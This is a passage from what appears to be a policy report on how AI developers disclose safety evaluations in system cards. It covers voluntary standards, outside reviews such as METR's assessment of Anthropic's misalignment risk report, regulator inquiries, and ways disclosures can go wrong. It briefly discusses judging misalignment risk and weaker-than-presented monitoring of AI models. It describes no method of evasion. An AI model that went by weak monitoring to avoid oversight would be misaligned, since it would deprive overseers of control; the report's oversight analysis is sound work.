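STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is voluntary. It invites companies to use it when writing their reports and outsiders to grade the results, so a developer that never adopts it can still receive a grade. Some system cards from autumn 2026 meet individual criteria, such as giving thresholds for a test, but this doesn't show that their developers adopted the standard, since they may have had their own reasons to publish a threshold.

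*Evaluation Cards* observes that AI documentation has historically not caught on when evaluators must fill it in by hand. Its survey of 635 benchmarks found that the typical benchmark had information for 10.7% of the fields in the proposed record. When a developer and an outside party both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers filled in none of the basic fields needed to reproduce the result, and the outsiders filled in 16.6%. Outsiders also omit most of this information, but they have less reason to assume that readers will trust them.

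An outside reviewer can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which a checklist cannot do. In October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's Risk Report that covers misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

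Although METR did not review proxy labels, its distinction matters for item 22.1, because a conclusion that depends on limited ability will stop being valid as models improve, even if every test score stays the same. Someone who reads only the conclusion would not know which scores to keep watching. The weakness of such reviews is that the developer has to agree to them and chooses what to show the reviewer.

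Consumer protection agencies can investigate developers without their consent. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had confirmed that it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Nothing in these reports suggests that the agency is looking at how system cards label their scores.

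The US Federal Trade Commission could use its general powers against an exaggerated safety claim. Its long-standing policy is that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim before making it. A sound test would be enough to support "refused 92% of test requests", but "protects your family from fraud" would need evidence about fraud. This policy could discourage exaggeration in advertisements, but it might also lead lawyers to replace specific statements with vague ones.

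### Boilerplate

Vague wording is the likeliest way for a disclosure rule to fail. A developer could put this beside every score:

> Safety evaluations are imperfect proxies for real-world risk, and results may not generalise to all settings.

The sentence is true but gives the reader no information about any particular test. The mismatched CONSORT forms show that people will tick a box without providing the information it stands for, and the artery-wall example shows that the word "validated" alone can pass for evidence.

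An auditor can detect boilerplate by checking whether a disclosure is specific to the score it accompanies. If the paragraph beside a refusal rate would be equally true beside a biology quiz score, it is too general. An auditor can also compare a card with its predecessor. If the developer changed the test but used identical words to describe the gap between the test and what it stands in for, the developer probably did not give that gap much attention.

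Developers can honestly repeat the sentence "We know of no study that links this score to harm" and should not have to reword it each time, because it will be true of most safety scores for years.

Blanco and colleagues suggest that authors give the section and paragraph where each checklist item appears, and that journals publish an updated checklist with the final paper. Both ideas would transfer easily to system cards. A card could end with a table showing where to find the sentence that names each score's target and the sentence on its validation. A missing sentence would leave a blank cell, which is harder to overlook than an omission in a 200-page card.

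### A target the score already meets

A developer can also avoid the proxy label by choosing a very narrow target:

> This score directly measures whether the model refuses the harmful requests in our test set.

All of this is accurate, but if the executive summary then calls the model safer, it will mislead readers, who will have in mind a much broader outcome than the one in the entry.

Medical researchers also disagree about which outcomes count as surrogates. La Cour and colleagues treated nausea and everyday functioning as outcomes that matter to patients. The 2022 protocol by Manyara and colleagues classed symptoms and functioning as surrogates, and counted only severe illness, quality of life and death as final outcomes. A trial that measured nausea would need a surrogate label under the second definition but not the first. Length of hospital stay is even harder to classify, because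 some patients want to go home early and others feel safer on the ward.

These disputes concern outcomes that patients can feel, so a reader may not be badly misled either way. Refusal counts are different because the public is no better or worse off when a model declines a test prompt. The remedy is to take the target from the claim the developer bases on the score, whether in the card, the launch post or the release decision, regardless of what the developer wrote in the entry.

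In a card, this failure appears when the entry is about "requests", "responses" or "scenarios" but the conclusion is about "users", "attackers" or "the public". A reader who sees one of the latter terms in the summary can check whether the entry reports harm to those people.

A target fixed by law would give developers less room to choose a narrow one, but only for the harms the law covers. California's threshold of 50 people excludes almost every case of fraud or self-harm, so a developer that used it for all its scores would still be choosing a narrow target.

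### Details that could help an attacker

Some details of a biological test could help someone who wants to build a weapon, or draw attention to a method they had not considered. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers replace such details with a statement from an outside party, such as a government AI safety institute. Developers can do this for any detail they reasonably believe they should not publish, including details the standard does not mention.

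The objection is strong for test questions, model answers and laboratory methods, but weak for most of what the surrogate checklists cover. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a quiz score is a proxy, that nobody has validated it, or that the developer plans a laboratory trial. A successful validation study might reveal which skills matter most, so the developer could publish the strength of the association and give the list of skills only to the outside reader.

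METR's review shows why someone outside the company should see the material it withholds from the public. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but the omission affected how the evidence looked. The public learned this only because an outsider had read the examples and was free to comment.

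A useful attestation therefore has to cover the effect of the omission as well as its existence. It might read:

> We read the full test and all the results. The public entry omits the laboratory methods. We think a reader who saw the methods would reach the same conclusion about the score. We know of no study that links the score to harm.

The warning signs in a card are a phrase such as "withheld for security reasons" that doesn't name anyone outside the company, or an attestation that confirms only that someone received a file. California's law provides a partial safeguard. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, justify removing it and keep the full version for five years.

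An attestation won't help if a company also hides results from the reviewer. STREAM cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Only someone with legal powers or an employee willing to speak out is likely to expose that kind of deception.

### Time before a release

STREAM describes company teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. A new requirement to write about every proxy could take time away from the people still checking the tests.

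But developers can do most of the writing earlier. In the rewritten virology entry for Claude Mythos 5.1, only the score, the model version and the comparison with the previous model depend on the results. The developer can write down the target, the reason for using a proxy, the state of the evidence and the follow-up plan when it chooses the test. Medical research offers some support for doing this early. *A longitudinal assessment of trial protocols approved by research ethics committees* cites a finding that more careful planning could have avoided about a third of the protocol amendments submitted to French ethics committees.

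Templates and software can save more time. STREAM comes with a three-page template, and *Evaluation Cards* gathers facts automatically from existing sources so evaluators don't have to retype them. Software of this kind can only copy what someone has already recorded, such as a model version or a sample size, so a person who knows the test will always have to write the validation statement.

It also helps that the trial checklists' requirements were feasible. Manyara and colleagues found published examples for 10 of the 11 items in CONSORT-Surrogate, even though those reports were written without a checklist to follow.

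System cards written in a hurry tend to have recognisable flaws. An entry may cite evidence about a model two generations old without dating the evidence, or the tests run last may have no entries. Two passages may contradict each other, as they do in the Mythos 5.1 card about which version Anthropic tested. Such a contradiction gives an auditor a reason to check the neighbouring entries, though it does not prove that the team was rushed.

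A developer that runs out of time could publish the score with a dated note that its entry is missing, then add the entry later through a change log like the one in OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2. This should be a last resort, because most people who read about the score will do so in launch week.
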